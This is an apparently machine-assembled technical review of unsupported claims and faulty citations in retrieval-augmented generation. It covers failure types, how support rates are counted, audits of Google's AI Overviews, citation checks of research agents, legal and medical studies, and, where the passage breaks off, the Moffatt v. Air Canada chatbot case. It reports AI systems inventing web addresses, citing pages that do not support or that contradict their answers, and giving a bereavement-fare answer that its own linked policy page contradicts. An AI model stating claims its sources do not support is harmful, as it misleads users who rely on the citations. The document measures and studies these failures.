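# Unsupported claims and faulty citations in retrieval-augmented generation: measurement, citation checks and thresholds for high-risk questions

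## How cited answers are built and how they fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the passages it finds to a large language model, a program trained to produce text. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with citations. Legal research tools, medical question-answering systems and company chatbots work this way. Readers can use the citations to check each statement against its source, but the source may not contain the statement, or may contain it with a condition that the answer leaves out.

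An invented case shows how. An insurer's page on home policies reads: "Policyholders may cancel within 14 days for a full refund. This does not apply if a claim has been made." A customer who bought a home policy ten days ago asks the insurer's chatbot whether she can have her money back. A good answer tells her that she can cancel for a full refund provided she has made no insurance claim. (The insurer's "claim" is a request for payment. Without the word "insurance" in front of it, a claim here is one factual statement in an answer, small enough to check by itself.)

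### From question to cited answer

Before the customer types a question, the system splits its documents into passages, often called chunks. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organizers cut almost 11 million web documents into windows of ten sentences, starting a new window every five sentences, which produced about 113.5 million passages. The overlap keeps any two neighboring sentences together in at least one window. Without it, a cut between the insurer's two sentences would leave the refund promise in one passage and "This does not apply" at the start of the next, with nothing to show what "this" means.

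Before searching, some systems rewrite the question, so "money back" might become "cancellation refund home policy". *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this step among several points of intervention. The search itself usually combines word matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, gave participants a baseline system that merged the results of two search models, each of which returned 1,000 candidates.

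A slower model next reorders the candidates by relevance, and only the top few go forward. In Cochran's *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), the system tested on research papers kept only five passages. This step can remove evidence the answer needs. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence and named the one with four years. The search had found a passage giving the other defendant eight years, but that passage ranked too low to reach the writing model.

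The model then writes an answer using the question, the remaining passages and what it learned in training. Most systems have it insert citations as it writes, and some add a check at this stage. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a system for scientific research that requires every citation to point to a passage the search returned. This rules out invented sources, but the cited passage may still not support the sentence next to it.

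A correct citation also doesn't prove that the model used the source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, twice on each question, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones made the model add or drop the citation. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study tested only one small model on short factual questions, and larger models may behave differently, but the result is still a reason to check citations.

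Some systems have a last step in which a verifier, a model or program, judges whether a passage supports a claim. The usual standard is entailment, which means that if the passage is true, the claim must be true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a question that people can answer without training in logic: would a reader accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement? For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, then according to that passage he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age.

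The test applies to what a statement means in context, so a chatbot's "Yes, you can" has to become "A customer who bought a home policy ten days ago can get a full refund" before anyone can judge it. This rewriting can also introduce errors. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it could fail a fact-check because of Smith's views on healthcare. Rewriting can also drop a condition. If a program extracts "the customer gets a full refund" from an answer that began "If you have made no insurance claim", the verifier will judge a statement the chatbot never made.

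The text the verifier reads matters as much. The cited span is the exact stretch of source text that a citation points to, not the whole page or document. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that citing a long sentence or paragraph can bring in much irrelevant text, while citing a single sentence can omit what the reader needs to verify the answer. On the insurer's page, a span that covers only the first sentence omits the exception.

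Many verifiers return a support score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well a passage supports a claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial verifier, gives an example that uses encyclopedia-style text about the film *Titanic* as the source. The answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It was released in 1997." scores 0.99. Changing the second sentence to "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" lowers the score to 0.54. The new sentence gets no citation because the service treats each sentence as one claim and requires the source to entail all of it. The documentation describes the answer's score as a loose approximation of the fraction of claims with support. A support score is a probability only after calibration, which means adjusting the scores until about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 have support, so the 0.54 here should not be read as a 54%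 chance.

A support threshold is the score below which the system flags, removes or withholds a claim or an answer. Google's service has a related setting, 0.6 by default, that controls how strong a citation must be before the service attaches it. Choosing a threshold is a statistical problem with its own theory, but the choice also depends on intent, the type of request a user is making. Questions about an insurer's opening hours and about a refund deadline have different intents, and a wrong answer to the second does more harm.

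### Four failures

Suppose the chatbot tells the customer that she has 30 days to cancel and cites the home-policy page, which gives 14. This is unsupported generation, which means the model generates a claim that is not in the retrieved text. The chatbot would make the same error if it promised the money within five working days, because the page doesn't mention payment times. The second kind of error is harder for a reader to notice because nothing on the page contradicts it.

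Now suppose that the search returned only the cancellation form, which doesn't answer the question. This fault is inadequate evidence coverage, and it exists before the model writes anything. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person. If the model writes "Yes, within 14 days" anyway, it adds a second fault, unsupported generation, even if the answer happens to be right. Leung and colleagues recorded a real case of both faults. Their system was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. It had passages about 2018 but none about fundraising, and it answered that the company had raised nothing.

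The chatbot might also state the rule in full, including the exception, but cite the insurer's page on car insurance, which doesn't mention home policies. This is misattribution, in which the cited source does not support the claim, whether or not another source does. A verifier that compares the answer with everything the search returned will miss the error if the home-policy page is among the results, while one that reads only the cited span will catch it if it judges correctly. The customer who clicks the link finds nothing about her policy and can't tell whether the claim is miscited or made up.

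The fourth failure is a dropped qualification, where the answer omits a condition, exception or degree of certainty that is in the source. For example, the chatbot replies "Yes, you get a full refund" and cites the correct page, but leaves out the exception for customers who have made an insurance claim. This failure is the hardest of the four to detect, because the first sentence on the page, read alone, seems to support the reply, and only the second shows that it is too strong. The reply is false for a customer who made an insurance claim last week, though it does no harm to one who has made none. The model may have dropped the exception when writing the answer, or a much earlier split of the page may have kept the second sentence out of the model's input.

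The wording of a bad answer is a poor guide to which part of the system needs repair. Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort 832 wrong answers from their own pipeline by the earliest stage at fault. Splitting the documents, searching them and writing the answer each accounted for roughly three in ten errors, and reranking the search results for 7%. Outright fabrication was the main error in just 34 cases, compared with 178 in which the model misread a passage it had been given. These proportions are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage only 58% of the time, and the annotators attributed errors to search more often than it did. Even so, a large share of the errors began before the model wrote its answer.

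### Support is not truth

All four failures concern how an answer relates to a text. An answer can have any of them and still be true, or have none of them and still be false.

Suppose the insurer shortened its cancellation period to 10 days last month, but the search index still holds the old page. The answer "You can cancel within 14 days if you have made no insurance claim" is then fully supported but false. Or suppose the chatbot adds that the refund will go back to the card the customer paid with. The insurer does do this, but no retrieved passage mentions it, so the claim is true but unsupported. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) likewise distinguishes answers that are correct but ungrounded from answers that are grounded but wrong because the source is wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls both kinds "hallucination", but separates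 "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from "faithfulness" hallucinations. This is one reason two studies of "hallucination" may measure different things.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factuality out of their test because judging it also requires assessing the quality of the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, divides the reader's task into checking whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A verifier checks only whether the source supports the claim.

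Strong models often give true answers that the retrieved passages don't support, because they can draw on their training. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a competition on scientific questions, GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically did not come from them. The team's own pipeline abstained when the passages lacked the answer, and metrics based on relevance or word overlap penalized it for abstaining. Support still matters to the insurer's customer, because an answer drawn from training is probably about another insurer's policy, and she can't check it.

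### What a rate counts

The unsupported-claim rate is the share of checked claims that a named verifier finds unsupported. The rate can change substantially depending on which claims are checked, which verifier is used, and what counts as unsupported.

In a hypothetical set of ten chatbot answers, each with four sentences and two claims per sentence, 60 of the 80 claims carry a citation. The verifier finds that 6 of the 60 lack support in their cited span. These 6 claims are in six different sentences across four answers. The full search results support 2 of the 6, as well as 15 of the 20 uncited claims.

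| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cited claims, against their cited spans | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| All claims, with uncited ones treated as unsupported | 26 of 80 | 32.5% |
| All claims, against everything retrieved | 9 of 80 | 11% |
| Sentences with a wrongly cited claim | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Answers with a wrongly cited claim | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The same ten answers can have a hallucination rate of 10% or 40%, depending on whether the rate counts claims or answers, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested combinations of search method and model on questions about the GDPR, the European data protection law. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not address it. GPT-4 with keyword search hallucinated 2.9% of its claims, compared with 4.7% for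 Mixtral-8x7B with embedding search. However, 30.9% of GPT-4's answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 21.5% of Mixtral's.

Answer length explains most of the difference. If each claim fails independently with probability *p*, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula gives about 33% for GPT-4, whose answers averaged 13.5 claims, and 25% for Mixtral, whose answers averaged 6. The measured figures are a little lower, as expected when failures cluster in some answers. The share of answers with at least one failure is the relevant figure for a reader who will act on the whole answer. A developer comparing two models needs both that share and the failure rate per claim, along with the average answer length.

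A single claim has no natural size. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into two claims, and those can be split further, down to "California exists". A program that splits text finely counts more trivial claims that pass, which lowers the measured rate of unsupported claims.

A rate is easiest to distort through uncited claims. If the 6 bad citations in the example were deleted, the first row of the table would become 0 of 54, a perfect score, even though the wording of the answers would be the same. The second and third rows would not change. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, addressed this by reporting both citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support.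 They counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

TREC uses a weighted version that gives half a point for partial support. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence has partial support, one has full support and one has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) notes that removing a bad citation can raise precision without lowering recall, unless it was the sentence's only remaining citation, in which case the sentence scores zero.

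"Unsupported" also needs a clear definition. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness metric that penalizes only claims that contradict the retrieved text. Systems with retrieval scored around 0.90, while the model without retrieval scored 0.978 because there was no text to contradict.

The definition should also name the verifier, because verifiers make mistakes too. Cochran had two people label 100 cited claims, and they agreed with each other on 94. The automatic scorer initially agreed with them on 50 to 54. Cochran then found that it had been reading only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence cited by the RAG system, and fixing this raised agreement to between 65 and 69.

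## Audits of deployed systems

In 2026 three teams audited Google's AI Overviews, the short answers with links that appear above the ordinary search results. Google's Gemini model writes these answers from web pages. One team found that 11% of claims lacked support, and another found that roughly half of cited statements lacked support. The third found that most of the correct answers contained something their links didn't support. All three teams worked from outside Google. They sent it questions, saved the answers and the linked pages, and had a verifier compare the two. Differences in what they counted and which text they checked explain much of the gap between their figures, but probably not all of it.

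### Three audits of AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April. Google generated an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions. The team used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into self-contained claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited.

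Of 98,020 claims checked against their cited pages, 11.0% failed. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its sources mentioned. Another 4.1% of the claims conflicted with the cited pages. Most of these contradicted a page outright. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the rest, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

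Two people relabeled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each of its five labels, and ended up agreeing with 98. Both errors rated a claim too favorably. But 20 verdicts per label is a small sample. One error among the 20 claims labeled "clear" is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 25%, and that label covers 85% of all claims. The annotators also found that the splitting step had missed about a sixth of the facts in the overviews, so the verifier never checked them.

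Two other problems could make the 11% rate too high. First, the team didn't collect the text of social media and video pages, and more than half of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Second, pages with live data changed before the crawler reached them. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support because the overviews gave current temperatures and wind speeds, which had changed on the weather pages by the time they were crawled.

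Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested only health questions. Over three days in September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

The team verified statements with HallOumi, a small open model designed to compare generated text with source documents. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and gave HallOumi only the pages cited for it. A sentence passed if any passage in the cited pages gave it a support score of at least 0.5, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences passed.

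Only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements could be scored. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation, 17.8% were headings or conversational text, and 10.9% cited at least one page that the team couldn't read. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the scorable statements. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

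The team then checked the verifier on 100 statements. Of the 67 that human coders judged supported, HallOumi passed 51, or 76.1%. Of the 33 that they judged unsupported, it flagged 30. This gives it a catch rate of 90.9%, the catch rate being the share of truly unsupported claims or citations that a check flags. From these two figures it is possible to estimate the true support rate, *p*. HallOumi should pass 76.1% of the supported statements and 9.1% of the unsupported ones, and in total it passed 47.1%:

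0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*) = 0.471

The solution is *p* = 0.567, so the corrected estimate is that 56.7% of scorable statements had support (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 statements. Each coder judged a different set of statements, so there is no measure of how often two coders would have agreed.

The New York Times commissioned the third audit from Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. The newspaper's article, reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* in the Miami Herald, covers 4,326 searches in October 2025 and the same number in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the article reports that the links did not completely support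 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October. One overview linked to a list of Classical Music Hall of Fame inductees that included Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

The support figures come from fewer searches than the accuracy figures because Oumi kept only overviews whose links all pointed to a specific passage that it could find on the page (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). That left 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3. Of these, 1,472 were correct, and 842 of the correct ones (57%) had at least one unsupported claim. The comparison between October and February used 158 questions. The 37% and 56% in Webb's breakdown of those questions are shares of all the overviews, including the incorrect ones. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. Oumi checked its verifier, an unreleased successor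 to HallOumi, by hand on 25 correct overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes", that the benchmark contained incorrect information, and that "it doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." These objections have some merit. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed, which raises the error rate. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA result on a smaller, fact-checked version made by Google. Errors in the answer key affect the 91%, but they can't explain much of the 57%, because the support check compares an answer with its links and doesn't use the key. The complaint about unrepresentative questions applies to both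 figures.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Oumi, as told by Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March–April 2026 | September 2026 | October 2025 and February 2026 |
| Questions | Trending searches, half about sports | Health conversations | Difficult factual questions |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 3,474 | 1,609 (Gemini 3) |
| Unit | Single claim | Paragraph or bullet point | Single claim and whole answer |
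| Text checked | All pages the overview cited | Pages cited for that statement | Linked passages only |
| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi-8B | HallOumi++ |
| Human check | 100 verdicts, 98 confirmed | 100 statements, 81 confirmed | 25 overviews |
| Without full support | 11.0% of claims | 52.9% of scorable statements; 43.3% after correction | 33% of claims; 57% of correct answers |

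### Why the figures differ

The widest gap, between 11% and 56%, nearly disappears if both audits count whole answers. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in 41.9% of the overviews they checked, so 58% contained at least one unsupported claim. Oumi's corresponding figure for correct answers was 57%.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the answers differed in length. The overviews in Xu's sample averaged 13 claims each and those in Oumi's averaged 3, but the failure rate per claim was three times as high in Oumi's audit.

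The unit also matters for Agnoli's result, because a sentence can contain several claims. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a sentence with three claims is fully supported 70% of the time, and one with five claims 56% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller because unsupported claims cluster. Independence would predict that about 22% of Xu's overviews were fully supported, but the measured share was 41.9%. Agnoli's scoring rule also works against this effect, because it passes a bullet point when only half of its sentences are supported.

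The audits also checked claims against different text. Xu and colleagues passed a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even if the claim was attributed to the wrong one of those pages. Agnoli and colleagues counted such misattribution as a failure. Oumi was stricter still and checked only the linked passage, so a claim could fail even if the next paragraph on the same page supported it. The stricter tests are closer to the experience of a reader who checks a sentence by clicking its link, but Xu's test is better for determining whether Gemini made something up.

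HallOumi rejected 16 of the 67 statements that people judged supported, while Grok was too generous in both of its known errors. Correcting for HallOumi's errors adds almost 10 points to Agnoli's support rate of 47.1%, but the uncorrected rate is 42 points below Xu's 89.0%. Even the top of the corrected interval, 68.6%, is 20 points below Xu's rate. Neither team ran the other's verifier on its own overviews, and verifiers can disagree widely about identical outputs.

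Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, but their data provide only modest evidence for this. The support rate was 52.2% for the least complex questions and 46.3% for the most complex, and restricting the analysis to single questions of up to 44 words raised the rate to only 49.9%. The subject doesn't seem to be the reason either, because health was the best of Xu's 19 categories, with 94.8% of claims supported. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews, and a trending health search may have little in common with a parent's description of a child's head injury.

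The five months between the two audits may also account for some of the difference in their results, because Oumi's comparison suggests that support can change substantially when Google changes the underlying model.

The two 2026 estimates for health, Xu's 94.8% and Agnoli's 56.7%, differ by about 38 points. Xu's finer unit, wider choice of pages and more generous verifier all raise its figure relative to Agnoli's, and together they might account for most of the gap. Measuring how much each contributes would require scoring the same overviews both ways. Until that is done, the gap is not good evidence that overviews got worse between April and September, or that Google handles health questions especially badly.

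### Health questions, risk and accuracy

The health audit also examined how citations varied with risk. Agnoli and colleagues sorted HealthBench's seven themes into three levels by the likely harm from a poor answer. The high-risk level combined emergency referrals with "response depth", where an oversimplified answer can leave out information the user needs to make a decision.

The share of overviews with no citation rose from 6.4% at low risk to 8.1% at medium risk and 17.6% at high risk. Much of this increase seems to come from long questions. The questions behind uncited overviews averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the others, and among short single questions the share without citations rose only from 4.3% to 7.5%.

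Where there were citations, support did not rise or fall steadily with risk: before correction, the rates were 45.0% at low risk, 48.9% at medium risk and 46.4% at high risk. Health and politics did best in Xu and colleagues' data, which led them to speculate that Google might apply stricter grounding to consequential topics. No such effect is visible across these risk levels within health.

The health team had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the physicians' criteria. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning symptoms. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. A citation check would miss nearly all of these problems because it tests only the sentences in the answer.

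However, the low completeness score doesn't measure whether the overviews dropped qualifications from the pages they cited. The physicians' criteria describe what a good answer should contain, and the cited pages may have lacked that content too. HealthBench's criteria were also meant for somewhat longer answers than these overviews, which averaged 283 words.

For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim. The rate was 13.0% for emergency referrals and 35.4% for response depth, although both belong to the high-risk level. Setting a single policy for all high-risk questions would ignore this nearly threefold difference.

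An overview's support rate did not predict its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was 0.06 among short questions. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Measurement errors probably hide some of the relationship, since HallOumi was wrong about a fifth of the time and each overview had only about four scorable statements. For these overviews, a high support rate means that a reader can check the answer, but it does little to predict whether a physician would approve of it.

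### Research agents

Research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. A more basic problem with these agents is that the model can cite a web address that never existed.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% did not open, and 3% to 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The researchers counted this second group as hallucinated. Because the archive is incomplete, some of these addresses may have belonged to real pages that later disappeared. This could make the hallucination figures too high, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds for other reasons.

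In the study, Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 web addresses per question, and 13.3% of them had probably never existed. OpenAI's research agent cited 41 per question, of which 3.5% had probably never existed. The pooled rate for the two agents was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with a search tool, but the Google agent accounts for that difference. All these systems are now old. The study tested somewhat newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) on its second set of questions, and 8.2% of the addresses they cited did not open.

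Broken addresses are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three newer models a tool for testing addresses and let them revise their answers. The share of addresses that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. The fix also requires a model that can act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

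Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that a working link is weak evidence that the linked page supports the cited sentence. They had 14 models answer research questions from a pool of 130, then checked whether each cited sentence's link opened, whether the page was about the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the topic and factual judgments, and the team calibrated the factual ones by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

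Across the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% passed the factual test. Some newer versions scored lower on this test than earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report at all.

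Two features of the method may have made the factual scores too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been intended for only some of them. The relevance judge also read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the factual judge used the same extract, it would have failed claims whose support appeared later on the page, a fault like the one Cochran found in his automatic scorer.

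The team also varied the amount of searching. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls (requests to search or open a page) and measured the share of citations that passed the factual test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
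| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More searching lowered factual accuracy in both models, by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages at every setting. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to keep track of. Alternatively, a model may write a few simple sentences with two searches and more specific claims, which are harder to support, with 150. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the reports changed along with the number of searches. With only two models, it also can't show how general the effect is. But it is evidence against the assumption that an agent that reads more will cite more accurately.

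Grading each citation as a pass or a fail also obscures the many that fall in between. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) unsolved biomedical research questions and ten tools for searching the literature and other databases. Only about 35 of the models' 4,863 citations (0.7%) pointed to a record that didn't exist.

Jeong then had a language model compare 4,649 real citations with the claims next to them. It judged that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. One citation in the last group misattributed a true claim. A model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and cited an eye study that does not mention vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its text.

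Partly supported citations are the largest group. The pass rate is 84% if they count as passes and 37% if they don't. Some of these claims may have dropped a qualification from the paper. For others, the missing support may be in the full text, since the judge read only titles and abstracts.

The 15.9% is also uncertain. With Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%. When a judge read the full text for a sample of 149 citations, the rate was 16.1%, so using short extracts doesn't seem to have inflated the estimate. People without medical expertise flagged fewer wrong papers than the model judge did and agreed with it only weakly to moderately, and no medical experts have checked the verdicts. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations, so the overall rate mostly describes that one model. Its rate was 13.1%, compared with 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1,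 though the last figure comes from only 97 citations.

### Earlier studies in medicine and law

Two earlier studies from Stanford still shape discussion of medical and legal systems, but they tested much older products.

The medical study, SourceCheckup, appeared in a journal in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier round of tests. The researchers built a pipeline that generates typical medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits the answers into statements and checks each statement against the sources. They tested five models on 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, and found that most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. The checking model agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*,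 the study found that valid links did not guarantee full support, even for models with retrieval.

OpenBioRQ and the health audit of AI Overviews are newer measurements in the same field. Both confirm that working links and unsupported statements still occur together. They can't show whether the problem has shrunk since SourceCheckup, because the questions, units and verifiers all differ.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions, with the answers reviewed by hand. Some vendors had said their products avoided or eliminated hallucinations. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly said that a source supported a statement. By this definition, the three commercial tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About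 Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) lists the rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4.

These rates combine unsupported claims and false claims, which the AI Overviews audits measured separately. Westlaw's tool quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, so its claim was unsupported. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. That answer was wrong, but an older case could still support it, just as the insurer's outdated page supported a false answer.

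The results for the third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, show why a hallucination rate should be reported with an answer rate. The tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either failing to address them or citing nothing for its factual statements. At least 17% of all its answers were hallucinated, which is more than 42% of the complete answers. Lexis+ AI had a similar overall hallucination rate but was far more useful, because it answered 65% of the questions accurately.

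The journal accepted the article in March 2025, and the products have changed since the tests. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason. The study is good evidence that retrieval did not eliminate hallucinations in the versions tested, but the 17% and 33% rates may not apply to current versions. The more recent GDPR study by Das and colleagues doesn't update these numbers because it didn't test commercial products.

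### Causes that audits cannot identify

An auditor can see the question, the answer and the cited pages, but usually not the passages the system gave to the model. If no cited page supports a claim, the model may have drawn it from its training, or from a page that the system retrieved but didn't cite. Google may have supplied it from a live data feed, as it seems to have done for the weather. A cited page may also have changed before the auditor saved it. Webb acknowledges that Oumi's audit had this limit. The company assumed that Gemini had received the linked passages, page titles and addresses, but couldn't know.

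Inadequate evidence coverage is especially hard to detect from outside the system, because an unsupported sentence looks the same whether the search found nothing useful or it found the right page and the model ignored it.

Agnoli and colleagues also had difficulty explaining why support did not predict accuracy, and they offer three possible explanations. The cited pages might be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so following them faithfully doesn't help. Gemini might answer mainly from its training, or it might write the answer first and look for matching citations afterward. Better sources would help only in the first case. The team says that telling these explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

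Rao and colleagues found that, for four OpenAI models with search, every address that failed to open was also missing from the archive. A system that takes addresses from real search results should sometimes return an archived page that has since gone offline, so this suggests that the models were writing addresses from memory. The samples were small, at 296 to 402 addresses per model, and the researchers couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this explanation.

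Jeong ran the agents himself, so he could also test them without tools. On 657 difficult questions, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score on 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without them. GLM-5.1 did slightly better without tools, at 30.8% against 26.6%. Both models apparently got most of their results from information learned in training, which fits the second of Agnoli's explanations, although the models and task differ. Even this comparison doesn't show why a particular citation went wrong. To find the faulty component, an experimenter must control what the model receives and change one part of the system at a time.

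## Incidents and studies of readers

Audits count unsupported statements but don't track what happens to the people who read them. A legal dispute over an airline's chatbot and a campaign about Google's answers on liver tests illustrate some possible consequences of wrong or incomplete answers. Experiments and browsing records provide evidence on how readers treat citations.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

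Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the reply from Moffatt's screenshot.

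In the chatbot's reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to an Air Canada page titled "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the policy does not apply to requests made after the trip. The link worked and led to the right page, but the page contradicted the chatbot on the point that mattered to Moffatt.

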